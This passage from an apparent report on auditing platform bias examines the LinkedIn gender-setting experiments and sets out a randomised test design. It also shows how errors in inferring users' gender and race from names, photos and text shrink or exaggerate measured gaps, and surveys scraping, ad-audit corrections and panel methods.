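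LinkedIn could be right that it doesn't rank by gender even if the women get less reach than comparable men. But Ranger, Taylor and Ayling said that their reach rose after they changed only their gender setting, which LinkedIn says has no effect. Readers' prejudice can't explain the rise, because readers still saw the same names and photos. Either LinkedIn's statement is wrong, or something else raised these women's figures at the same time.

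### What else could have raised the figures

Of the many possible explanations, the most obvious is that many women changed several things at once. Cornish had ChatGPT replace phrases such as "clinician advocate" with language about "driving ethical growth", and rewrote old posts that had done badly. Her result could be due to the gender setting, the new profile, the new wording or better posts.

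Impressions also vary so much that they often rise or fall sharply by chance. Suppose, for example, that the natural logarithm of one author's impressions has a standard deviation of 1.2. About two-thirds of her posts then get between 0.3 and 3.3 times her median. If she compares two posts picked at random, the second has about a one in six chance of getting at least five times as many impressions as the first. If she compares two weeks of five posts each, the chance of at least a fivefold rise is about one in 25. If 400 such women each compared two weeks, about 16 would see their reach rise at least fivefold, and about 16 would see it fall to a fifth or less.

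Women whose reach rose after the switch are more likely to post about it than women who saw no change and had little to report. Once the hashtag had spread, a fivefold increase also fitted a popular explanation. Telford's review did find some null results, but nobody knows how many women tried the switch and didn't post about it, so the nine reported gains are weak evidence.

Timing makes chance gains even more likely. Many women tried the switch because their reach had slumped, and a slump that is partly bad luck tends to end on its own. With the same illustrative spread, if an author starts her test after a post at her own 20th percentile, her next post will typically do 2.7 times as well. Ayling's test is less vulnerable to this problem because she changed the setting on a whim over the summer, forgot about it and looked at her figures months later. But she only checked because other women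 were reporting gains, and her result also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those months.

Cornish's post about the experiment drew hundreds of comments, and readers of such a post could go on to read the author's others. Because LinkedIn's ranker uses popularity and past interactions, the extra attention could keep raising an author's reach for some time. Cornish noticed that her write-up, in her own voice, got fewer impressions than she had got used to during her "male" week, and took this as further evidence. Telford describes the same episode as a post going viral.

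Gallop and Evans's matched posts avoid several of these problems. The text and timing were identical, so neither can explain the gap. But the four people compared differed in much more than gender. Gallop had gathered her followers over many years on LinkedIn, and a ranker that uses past interactions would probably give her posts low scores for followers who had stopped responding. Dividing reach by follower count also inflates the result for small accounts, because LinkedIn can suggest posts to people who don't follow the account. Wang and Singhal's study of Bluesky also showed that large gaps between identical posts are not unusual.

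The women could still be right. Cooper's result, which suggests no preference for men, has the same weaknesses as the others, and neither it nor Ranger's, which suggests there is one, is proof.

### A better test

The cleanest experiment would change only the gender setting. Each woman would post as usual for six weeks, with her setting switched to "male" in three weeks chosen at random. Switching by week is more practical than switching by post, since a post collects impressions for days and a switch during that time would affect it. Random assignment makes a slump, a news event or an algorithm update as likely to fall in a "male" week as in a "female" one. Men should take part too, since their reach should fall when they switch to "female" if the setting matters.

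The organisers would publish their plan before the first week. In it, they would specify the outcome (say, the logarithm of impressions seven days after posting), the rules for excluding posts and the end date, and commit to reporting the results of everyone who enrolled. Participants would not mention the experiment on LinkedIn until it was over.

How many posts this takes depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. For a comparison of two arms of equal size, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of posts per arm is

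$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of log-impressions and $r$ is the ratio between the arms. For a 25% difference and the illustrative $\sigma$ of 1.2, this gives $22.6/0.0498\approx 450$:

| Impressions as "male" compared with "female" | Posts per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% more | 2,490 |
| 25% more | 450 |
| Twice as many | 47 |
| Five times as many | 9 |

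A woman who posts three times a week would need almost six years to detect a 25% difference alone. A group could do it much faster. Posts from the same week tend to do well or badly together, though, so they provide less information than independent posts would. If the correlation within a week is 0.2, the number of posts needed at three a week rises by a factor of $1+2\times0.2=1.4$, to about 630 per arm. Seventy women could supply enough posts for both arms in six weeks. Testing Cooper's suggestion that the effect depends on race would take about four times as many posts in total, assuming two groups of equal size and a difference between them as large as the effect itself.

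The bottom row of the table is the most useful for judging the claims made in November 2025. If the gender setting multiplied reach by five, one user could have shown it by randomly assigning about twenty posts to different gender settings.

The same experiment could also test wording with little extra work. Participants would write two versions of each post, one in their usual style and one in the assertive style that Cornish used, and a second random draw would decide which to publish. Every post would then count towards both comparisons. One version might simply be better written, so the plan should also specify how participants produce the assertive version.

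Names and photos are harder to test because readers see them. If "Luke" did better than "Lucy", the software might be favouring men, or readers might be, with the software following their clicks. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu, 2022) developed a test for bias that comes from the algorithm alone, and used it to measure gender bias in two LinkedIn algorithms. LinkedIn could separate the two explanations for the feed without involving readers. Hertel and colleagues already have software that rescores past feed sessions offline. If LinkedIn ran the retrieval model the same way on old posts, swapping only the posters' first names, it could measure how much a name alone changes who gets to see a post.

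## Inferring users' gender and ethnicity, and what the errors do

The women who tested their reach on LinkedIn knew their own gender, but an outside auditor with a million public posts usually has only each author's name, picture and some text. The auditor can ask people their gender and ethnicity or guess. Guessing is much cheaper, but the guesses are wrong more often for some groups than for others, and these errors can shrink, inflate or even reverse the disparity the audit reports.

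### How auditors label people

Asking users is the best method where it is practical, because they describe their own identity. But it is slow, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Meta and LinkedIn have asked users to volunteer demographic details for internal fairness tests, but outsiders can't see the answers, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). Some auditors use public records instead. A few American states list race in their voter files, but most, including California, don't collect it when people register, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026).

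Auditors usually guess users' gender from their first names. Software looks up each name in a reference list, such as US birth records, and finds what share of people with that name are women. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the software labels every Leslie a woman and gets 23% of them wrong. Using a list from the wrong country can also cause errors, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

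Auditors can also infer gender and ethnicity from photographs. Lockhart and colleagues cite research which found that software for inferring gender from faces was least accurate for dark-skinned women. Airbnb has people record the race they perceive from users' names and photos, which suits its aim of finding out whether hosts discriminate based on perceived race.

For race in the United States, the standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a neighbourhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

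$$\text{probability of group }k=\frac{q_k\,a_k}{\sum_j q_j\,a_j}$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of people with the surname who belong to racial group $k$, $a_k$ is the share of that group's members who live in the area, and the sum covers every group. Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 0.01% of the country's Black residents and 0.002% of its white residents live in a certain area. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is then $0.4\times0.01/(0.4\times0.01+0.6\times0.002)$, or 77%.

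BISG assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. An extended version adds first names. Both versions need census tables of race by surname and by small area, so neither transfers easily to countries without them.

Finally, an auditor can use a language model to infer users' gender or ethnicity from what they have written. If the audit tests how software ranks that same text, the labels are circular, as in the laboratory tests.

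### Whose labels are wrong

Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 people who had published social science articles and compared their answers with what software inferred from their names. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Its error rate was 13% for Chinese men and 43% for Chinese women. It was wrong for 57% of transgender people and, because it assigns only two genders, for every non-binary person.

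More training data would not fix most of the errors for Chinese names, because writing them in Latin letters removes the characters and tones that can distinguish masculine names from feminine ones. For example, a masculine Mandarin name and a feminine one can both become "Zhang Wei".

Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on 11,999 marathon finishers whose gender the organisers had recorded from the runners themselves. The error rates below include the few names that a tool declined to label:

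| Tool | Europe | Asia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 0.4% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| genderize.io | 2.4% | 17.3% | 26.0% |
| Gender API | 2.4% | 18.6% | 27.8% |

Runners from China made up 17% of the sample but accounted for about 83% of NamSor's errors. Some of these errors may come from how the study handled names. For the Shanghai, Tokyo and New York races, the team took the first word as the given name, but in Chinese the family name normally comes first. But the pattern matches Lockhart and colleagues' survey too closely for name order to explain all of it.

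All three tools had an overall error rate below 10%, the team's standard for accuracy. They would not meet that standard on a platform with mostly Asian users, but an auditor who read only the overall result might still use them there.

Labels for race have the same problem. The best of the four tools that Lockhart and colleagues tested was right for 86% of scholars overall. It mislabeled 55% to 80% of Black, Middle Eastern or North African, and Filipino scholars, but fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars.

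Accuracy also depends on how an auditor calculates it. Xin and colleagues applied the version of BISG that uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which is the share of "Black" labels that were right. In the same data, the software labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white. It labelled 91% of white voters correctly.

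Language models also have built-in biases that affect which users they classify correctly. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which people stated who they were, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 to infer gender, country and age group from the remaining messages. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It placed 95% of Indians in the right country, compared with 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis, and it placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group.

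In its explanations, the model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but the errors were consistent with these explanations. Of the 124 times it named a country outside the study, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times. The figures also imply that it labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian, so it did not mistake every misclassified Nigerian or Pakistani for a Westerner. Llama 3.3 is now an old model and newer ones may do better, but an auditor would have to test them on the users being studied.

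### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose that in one week 50% of the men on a platform and 40% of the women reach at least 100 readers. The auditor doesn't know anyone's gender and uses labels, of which a share $p_W$ of the "woman" labels and a share $p_M$ of the "man" labels are right. If the errors are unrelated to reach, each labelled group is a mixture of women with the usual reach for women, $\mu_W$, and men with the usual reach for men, $\mu_M$:

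$$\text{labelled women}=p_W\mu_W+(1-p_W)\mu_M$$
$$\text{labelled men}=p_M\mu_M+(1-p_M)\mu_W$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{observed gap}=(p_W+p_M-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

The multiplier depends on the mix of users as well as on the software. If the software labels 80% of women and 80% of men correctly, the result for 1,000 users is:

| | Half are women | A fifth are women |
|---|---|---|
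| Women labelled "woman" | 400 | 160 |
| Men labelled "woman" | 100 | 160 |
| "Woman" labels that are right | 80% | 50% |
| "Man" labels that are right | 80% | 94% |
| Observed gap (true gap: 10 points) | 6 points | 4.4 points |

When women are a small minority, even a modest error rate among men means that many of the users labeled as women are men. This shrinks the measured gap between the groups and makes it harder to detect. The number of users an audit needs is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 4.4 points takes about five times as many users as detecting one of 10 points.

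These errors are a particular problem when auditors compare countries. At the error rates that Lockhart and colleagues found for Chinese scholars, a 10-point gap in a group that is half women would appear as 4.8 points. At genderize.io's error rate for European marathon runners, the same gap would appear as about 9.5 points. An auditor could conclude that a platform treats women much more equally in China than in Europe, when the only difference is how well romanised names indicate gender.

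Auditors often try to reduce errors by keeping only the labels the software is confident about. When Sebo and colleagues required 90% confidence, NamSor's error rate among the remaining names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. This kind of cutoff also removes some groups more than others. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* found that it undercounts Black authors in the United States, many of whom share surnames with white Americans.

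Another option is to use the probabilities directly, counting each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman. Lockhart and colleagues recommend this for totals, such as the number of women in a field, but it can make a gap between groups look even smaller than simple labels do. Suppose half of the users have names that are 80% female and the other half have names that are 20% female. In the first half 42% reach 100 readers, and in the second half 48% do. Weighting everyone by probability gives 43.2% for women and 46.8% for men, a gap of 3.6 points, compared with 6 points using simple labels. A regression on the probability of being a man is more accurate if names are related to reach only through gender. Reach rises by 6 points as that probability rises by 0.6, which implies the full 10-point gap.

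### When the errors depend on reach

Errors that are unrelated to reach can only shrink a gap. Unfortunately, errors are often related to it. Take the platform with equal numbers of women and men and 80% accuracy for each, and let the mislabelled people differ from the rest of their gender. The true averages stay at 40% for women and 50% for men in every row:

| Reach of women labelled "man" | Reach of men labelled "woman" | Labelled women | Labelled men | Observed gap |
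|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 42% | 48% | 6 points |
| 55% | 35% | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| 30% | 55% | 45% | 45% | None |
| 20% | 60% | 48% | 42% | 6 points in favour of women |

The accuracy is the same in all four rows, so an auditor can't tell from an accuracy figure which row applies.

The measured gap could be exaggerated if readers make the same mistakes as the software. If readers take women with ambiguous names for men and click on their posts more, the women the software mislabels will have unusually high reach. In that case the inferred label may be more useful than the true one, because readers are reacting to the name. Lockhart and colleagues advise using name-based labels in studies of how others perceive people and avoiding them in studies of identity.

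An audit could miss a gender gap if the software labels the least visible women as men. For example, Chinese women writing in English might be less visible than other women and also have names from which the software struggles to infer gender. Counting them as men would then lower the average visibility recorded for men.

Xin and colleagues measured both effects in data on car insurance. They assigned each North Carolina voter in 100 postal areas the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same area. Using voters' stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Mixing up the groups as the software did, with everything else unchanged, reduced the gap to $1.71. With the actual premiums and the inferred labels, the gap was $3.42.

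The labels exaggerated the gap because the software uses addresses to infer race and insurers use them to set premiums. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled "Black" and also pays that area's higher premium. The test is close to a worst case, since premiums in these data could vary only by area, age and gender. But even after controlling for gender, age and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by stated race ($1.74). Audits of a social platform that uses location to choose posts could have the same kind of error.

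A single correction factor can't fix all of these errors either. Lockhart and colleagues found that the error rate for race varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars (the paper is inconsistent about which direction applies to which group). Anyone who corrected for the average error rate and then compared social classes would still get the wrong answer.

### Correcting the results of ad audits

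Advertising is where auditors have worked hardest on corrections. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform's software decides which members of it see the ad, a step known as ad delivery. To find out whether the software favours one group, auditors run two ads at the same time to the same audience, for instance one for hip-hop and one for music in general. Both ads face the same prices and the same people online, so a difference in who sees them comes from the software. The skew is

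$$D=s_2-s_1$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of each ad's viewers who belong to the disadvantaged group.

The auditor has to label people before the ads run, because the platform reports only totals afterwards. Imana and colleagues proved that, if the software responds to people's true race, wrong labels always make real skew look smaller and never create skew where none exists.

These errors can hide most of the skew in an ad's delivery. In their North Carolina sample, with a 50% cut-off, 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black. Suppose a job ad reaches 8.7% of the Black users in the audience and 11.3% of the white users, while the comparison ad reaches 10% of both. With correct labels and groups of equal size, an auditor would measure a skew of 6.5 points. With these error rates, the auditor would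 measure about 2.2 points, assuming the ads reached the few people from other groups at the same rates as white users.

Imana and colleagues base their correction on error rates measured on people whose race is known. They work out the delivery rate and skew that would have produced the totals the platform reported, then move the expected number of viewers from each labelled group to the other. In simulated ads, the corrected test found skew that the uncorrected one missed, mainly when the audience or the skew was small.

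The method needs error rates for the same audience. These are easiest to get in places like North Carolina, where auditors have the least need to infer race because voter files already list it. The correction enlarges chance variation as well as the skew. Imana and colleagues put the corrected counts into the ordinary significance test, treat the error rates as exactly known and leave their variation to future work. Unless the auditor also widens the margin of error, the test will give false alarms more than the usual 5% of the time.

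The guarantee that errors only shrink the skew also depends on the software responding to users' true race. Imana and colleagues find some support for this condition at Meta, whose delivery software relies on detailed behavioural data. If the software responded partly to neighbourhood, the errors would be related to the outcome, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Users whom the platform can't label

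Some users get no label. Google sorts the people who see search ads into male, female and unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group on its own. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, cite research suggesting that these users are more likely to be non-binary or to be poor, since poor people leave fewer traces online. An audit that drops unlabelled users may miss the people with the least visibility.

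Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. When the agency told Google to maximise clicks, 55.0% of the labelled impressions went to men. The team then split the budget between separate campaigns for women and men. In one version they left out unknown users, and in the other they added them to the campaign for one gender or the other:

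| Campaign | Men's share of labelled spending | Men's share of labelled impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Split, with unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Split, without unknown users | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Leaving out the unknown users made the split more effective but also more expensive per impression. Corpus and Koenecke recommend including them as a compromise. Including them brought spending closer to equality, but the change in who saw the ads was 0.3 points, much smaller than the margin of error of about 1.4 points. The original campaign also ran from April to November 2024 and the split campaigns in January and February 2025, so the season could explain some of the difference.

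These percentages exclude unlabelled users. If 20% of viewers were unlabelled and 55% of the rest were men, men's true share could be anywhere from 44% to 64%. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several plausible mixes of unlabelled users and mostly got results close to the figures for labelled users, but the results varied with the mix they assumed.

### Reporting a range

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor who has to infer gender from names. The auditor has one dataset of names and outcomes and another of names and genders, but can't match individuals across the two. They prove that this is generally not enough to determine the gap in outcomes between genders, however much data the auditor collects.

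Suppose that, among people with a certain name, a share $p$ are women and a share $y$ reach 100 readers. The share who are women and also reach 100 readers must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p+y-1)\;\le\;P(\text{woman and reached})\;\le\;\min(p,\;y)$$

Adding up the lowest and highest possible values over all names gives the full range of gaps that fit the data. For the platform with equal numbers of women and men and a true gap of 10 points, the ranges are:

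| Accuracy of names | Possible gap in men's favour |
|---|---|
| 80% | −34 to +46 points |
| 95% | −1 to +19 points |
| 99% | +8 to +12 points |

The range would be narrow enough to use with European names and the best tool, but almost useless with romanised Chinese names. Even at 95% accuracy, the auditor can't quite rule out a slight advantage for women.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 American mortgage applications, guessing race from county and income. Every range contained both the true gap in approval rates and zero. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges. An auditor can get a single number instead of a range by assuming that women and men with the same name have the same reach on average, but that difference is often what the audit is meant to find.

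Reporting a wide range is more honest than reporting a single figure whose accuracy depends on an assumption that the available data can't test, even if the range seems a disappointing result for an expensive audit.

Auditors can do better if they can ask some users their gender. With truthful answers from a random sample of about 770 users, half of them women, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. With labels that are 80% accurate, the auditor would need about 2,150 users for the same chance, and the gap would still appear as 6 points. But it is hard to get a random sample to answer, because people who rarely use a platform may be both less visible and harder to reach.

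### Whether auditors should label people without asking

Many people object to inferring gender or ethnicity even when the inference is accurate. Lockhart and colleagues argue that guessing someone's gender denies them a say in their own identity, especially if they chose initials or an ambiguous name to avoid such guesses. They also cite research showing that people find it more harmful when an algorithm misgenders them than when a person does. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) raises ethical objections and doubts about whether names measure identity at all. Three of its authors are trans and have names that the common tools probably can't interpret.

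A file listing users' probable ethnicity can also remain after the audit ends, and it is useful to advertisers, governments and harassers. CDT (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes a long history of demographic data being used against vulnerable groups. Zaman and Garimella had collected their Indian participants' caste but refused to test whether the model could guess it, because they feared making such profiling seem legitimate.

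European Union data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin but not to data on gender, so labelling users by ethnicity generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis, such as research. Zaman and Garimella follow legal scholars who argue that the law protects what people disclose much better than what others infer about them. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter view, ruling in 2022 that data also count as sensitive if someone could use them to infer a person's sexual orientation.

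American law bars lenders from discriminating by race, but for most loans other than mortgages it also bars them from asking applicants their race. Regulators therefore used BISG in the case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans in 2013. Republican staff in the House of Representatives called the method junk science. Xin and colleagues' results suggest the critics were right to question the precision of the estimates, but their objection is weaker because the law didn't allow a better way to measure the gap.

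The main argument for labelling is that discrimination is hard to prove without it, because a platform that stores no data on race can still treat races differently through proxies. Audits that matched Facebook ads to voter records contributed to a lawsuit by the US Justice Department and a settlement in 2022, under which Meta built a system to reduce skew in housing, job and credit ads. That system itself estimates race with BISG. Imana and colleagues also cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race misstated the size of disparities but could still help to show their direction.

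Auditors sometimes stretch this argument too far. It supports estimating a gap for a large group and then deleting the individual labels, but not publishing those labels or letting a platform use them to decide what someone sees. The argument is also weaker when users can be asked directly. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* favors asking because it is more accurate and more ethical, and defends guessing mainly for historical records, whose subjects no one can survey. Platforms can survey their users or let a trusted third party hold the answers, an approach that Xin and colleagues describe from British government work.

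Auditors can identify non-binary users only by asking them, because a tool with two gender categories misclassifies all of them and an audit without gender labels doesn't count them.

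## Scraped rankings, browser panels and donated data

Besides accurate labels, an auditor needs real outputs to compare. Without a platform's cooperation, outsiders can copy the rankings and counts it displays, record what a panel of paid users sees, or ask users to donate the history the platform keeps on them. These methods capture the results real people got, which sock puppets can only imitate. But the auditor usually sees only what the platform showed, not the pool of candidates it selected from.

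### Followers and trends on Twitter

A decade ago, researchers could draw large samples of public tweets from Twitter. In *Twitter's Glass Ceiling*, Nilizadeh, Groggel and colleagues (2016) used names and photos to infer how other people would perceive the gender of 94,645 users active in February 2015. About 27% came across as men and 27% as women, and the rest were ambiguous or had no usable name or picture. The team compared the users' followers, retweets and appearances on other users' topical lists.

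Women had a median of 200 followers, and men had 163. The team divided users into quarters by follower count and compared men and women within each quarter, controlling for account age, activity, topics and other traits. Men had 1% to 7% fewer followers than comparable women in the lower three quarters, but 2.24 times as many in the top quarter. The most retweeted men got 1.16 times as many retweets as the most retweeted women, but women appeared on more lists than comparable men.

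The figure of 2.24 may depend on very few people. Users in the sample averaged about 1,400 followers, or about 130 million in total, and a single account had 42 million of them. The regression compares averages, so the gender of a few celebrities could decide the result. Nilizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that famous people may have brought their advantage from offline life. Follower counts also build up over years and from many sources, so they can't isolate the effect of Twitter's own ranking. The sample excludes people who only read tweets, and the team labelled only users who had set their language to English.

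In *Who Makes Trends?* (2017), Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues studied the trending topics that Twitter chose to list. They checked the American list every five minutes from July to September 2016 and used a 1% sample of tweets to identify who had used each hashtag before it trended. Software inferred these early users' gender, race and age from their profile photos. Of about 4 million American users with a photo, only 1.7 million had one showing a single recognisable face.

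The team analysed 1,430 trends that had at least 100 labelled early users. The gender mix differed significantly from that of American Twitter users overall in 61% of these trends, and the racial mix did in 80%. Men were over-represented in 53% of trends and under-represented in 47%. Much of the difference probably reflects the variety of topics, since gaming hashtags attract men and hashtags about Justin Bieber attract women.

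Chakraborty and colleagues counted a group as under-represented when its share of a trend's early users was less than 80% of its share of all users. By this rule, middle-aged Black women fared worst, but small groups can easily fall below the threshold by chance. Multiplying the published shares suggests that middle-aged Black women were about 0.7% of users. If each trend had 100 early users drawn at random, about half of all trends would include no middle-aged Black women and would therefore count as under-representing them. A real shortfall may exist as well, but the rule can't separate it from chance. The study also didn't compare trends with hashtags that grew as fast but never trended, so it can't show whether Twitter's selection favoured any group.

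Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Auditors now tend to copy results from the screen through ordinary paid accounts, work on open platforms such as Bluesky, or recruit users.

### LinkedIn's ranking of job candidates

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) audited the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. The tool ranks people, not posts, and the results don't carry over to LinkedIn's feed, which runs on different software. But the tool is especially useful to auditors because a narrow enough search displays nearly the whole candidate pool.

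Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team ran 78 different searches from New York and copied the rankings of about 26,000 people. Forty were broad searches for a job title, such as "civil engineer" or "paralegal", and the team kept the top 200 results. For the other 38, a language model turned real job adverts into detailed searches, which the team narrowed until they could copy the full list of results. The team repeated most searches on five consecutive days.

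The team used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month and hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder on LinkedIn. The team roughly estimated that this left about 4.5 million people whose details it could see. In 12 of the detailed searches, fewer than 1% of the candidates had their details hidden.

To label gender, the team looked up first names in American birth records and then in two commercial tools. This method left 2.3% of people unlabelled, and its labels matched manual ones in 95% of 5,700 cases. For race, labels from software that uses full names matched those of human annotators only 65.5% of the time. Using only two categories, "white" and "other", raised this to 72%.

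LinkedIn's engineers had described in 2019 how the tool balances its lists by gender. It first scores candidates on how well they fit the search and how likely they are to reply. It then fills each position with the best-scoring candidate from whichever gender is furthest behind its share of the pool. If that share is $p$, the number of people of that gender in the top $k$, $c_k$, should satisfy

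$$\lfloor pk\rfloor\le c_k\le\lceil pk\rceil$$

If 40% of the pool are women, for example, the top 25 should contain exactly 10.

Suppose one gender makes up 40% of the pool but holds only 8 of the top 25 places, or 32%. Behzad and colleagues' first measure, a group's share of the pool minus its share of the top $k$, gives a shortfall of 8 percentage points. Their second, MinSkew, divides each gender's share of the top $k$ by its share of the pool, takes the log, and keeps the lower result, here $\ln(0.32/0.40)=-0.22$. LinkedIn had reported that balancing improved the average MinSkew of the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, equivalent to the worse-off gender going from 77% of its proportional share to 99%.

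### Women's shortfall at the top of the list

Behzad and colleagues found that women were under-represented in the top 25 of nearly every detailed search. In a statistical model covering 72 searches, the average MinSkew was −0.360 for the top 25 (70% of a proportional share) and −0.213 for the top 100 (81%). Both were significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011.

LinkedIn's figure is a poor benchmark, though, because even a random order would miss it. MinSkew always picks whichever gender happens to be behind, so chance alone pushes it below zero. Hidden and unlabelled candidates push it down further, because they take up places that count for neither gender. A fairer comparison is in the paper's appendix, where the team shuffled the candidates at random and recalculated each gender's average skew. Converted into percentages of a proportional share, the results are:

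| | Broad searches | Detailed searches | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, top 25 | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| Men, top 25 | 101% | 104% | 94% |
| Women, top 50 | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Men, top 50 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Women, top 100 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Men, top 100 | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Compared with a random order, women lose the most visibility in the first 25 places, which make up the first page of results, and mainly in the broad searches. Even that loss is uncertain, because women's skew varied so much between the roughly 30 broad searches that the margin of error just reaches the figure expected from a random order. The consistent direction across the detailed searches is better evidence that women appear less often on the first page. That page matters most because many recruiters won't read much further.

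The direction of the gender gap also depended on the occupation. Women were under-represented near the top of search results for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were under-represented there for human resources managers and interior designers.

The gap would shrink further down the list under any ranking, because the share of women in the top $k$ has to approach their share of the pool as $k$ approaches the size of the pool. This weakens Behzad and colleagues' inference from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn still balances its results in some way. Six of the eight searches that the team designed to have almost no hidden candidates returned between 111 and 166 people, so the top 100 was most of the list.

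An outsider can't tell why the audit and LinkedIn's own figures disagree. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, it may balance a list that includes people Recruiter Lite doesn't show, or its gender labels may differ from the audit's.

The results for race were inconclusive. In the detailed searches with almost no hidden candidates, neither group was consistently ahead. In the broad searches, white candidates appeared heavily under-represented compared with each occupation's national workforce, but the searches covered the New York area, whose workforce differs from the national one.

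### Candidates who drop out of the results

A recruiter may repeat a search over several days, so Behzad and colleagues also measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top $k$ on one day who are no longer there on a later day. In the broad searches, 81% of the women in the top 25 were gone four days later, compared with 73% of the men. In a model covering both kinds of search, women's churn was 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50, with no difference further down.

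Churn harms a candidate who disappears before a recruiter notices her. But if other women take her place, the same visibility is spread over more women. The team ruled out group size as the cause, but position could still explain the gap. If women in the top 25 tend to rank near the bottom, a small reshuffle will push more of them out. Scraping also can't distinguish a candidate whom LinkedIn demoted from one who found a job.

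The team wanted to test the ranking with invented candidates, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented this. The team asks LinkedIn to allow test profiles that only auditors can retrieve.

### Lists that people make

Exposure can be unequal without any ranking software. On Bluesky, users can publish starter packs, lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once. Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together?*, cite earlier research that found these packs accounted for up to 43% of new follows on some days. They collected 2,718 packs containing 144,987 accounts through Bluesky's open data interface and sorted them into 17 topics. They tested whether pack creators picked people like themselves more often than they would by choosing at random from accounts in the same topic.

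Curators chose members of their own gender more often than expected in all 17 topics, by between 2.9 points (academia) and 14.6 points (adult content). The difference was statistically significant in every topic except LGBTQ+ communities. Results for race varied much more. Curators of foreign-language packs chose members of their own race 17.8 points more often than expected, while curators of LGBTQ+ packs did so 8.2 points less often than expected.

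Curators' preference for their own gender reduces women's visibility because 72.5% of the curators with a gender label were men. The preference averaged about 7 percentage points across topics. If 36% of the available accounts belong to women, packs by men would contain about 29% women and packs by women about 43%. Given the share of curators who are men, women would get about 33% of the places overall. As in the network simulations, this shortfall can arise even when men and women favour their own gender equally.

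Adleyba and Varol can't tell whether curators favour their own gender or list people they already know. They also had too few gender labels to use more than half of the packs. More importantly, their comparison group contains only accounts that somebody put in a pack. The study therefore shows that men and women curate differently, but not how many women never appear in a pack.

### A paid panel on Facebook

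Scraping works only for what a platform shows to everyone or to every customer. To see personal feeds, auditors need people who will share theirs. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, paid Americans to install a program called Citizen Browser, which it describes in *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021). The program opened Facebook through the panellist's account one to three times a day and saved the page. Other software then removed names, photos and comments. Panellists reported their own gender, race, age and education, so the auditors didn't have to guess these details.

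About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not join. The program also required a desktop or laptop computer, which excluded anyone who went online only by phone. The Markup cites a 2019 survey in which 23% of Black and 25% of Hispanic households relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12% of white households. Hispanic people made up 5.6% of the panel but 16.4% of the population. People with no education beyond high school made up 15.6% of the panel but 38.3% of the population. An audit testing whether Facebook serves poorer people worse would have lacked data from many of them.

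The panel's best-known result on race came from The Markup's *Official Information About COVID-19 Is Reaching Fewer Black People on Facebook* (2021), which reported that official information about COVID-19 safety and vaccines reached a smaller share of Black panellists than of other groups. The analysis drew on sponsored posts, so the gap may reflect advertisers' choice of audience as well as Facebook's software.

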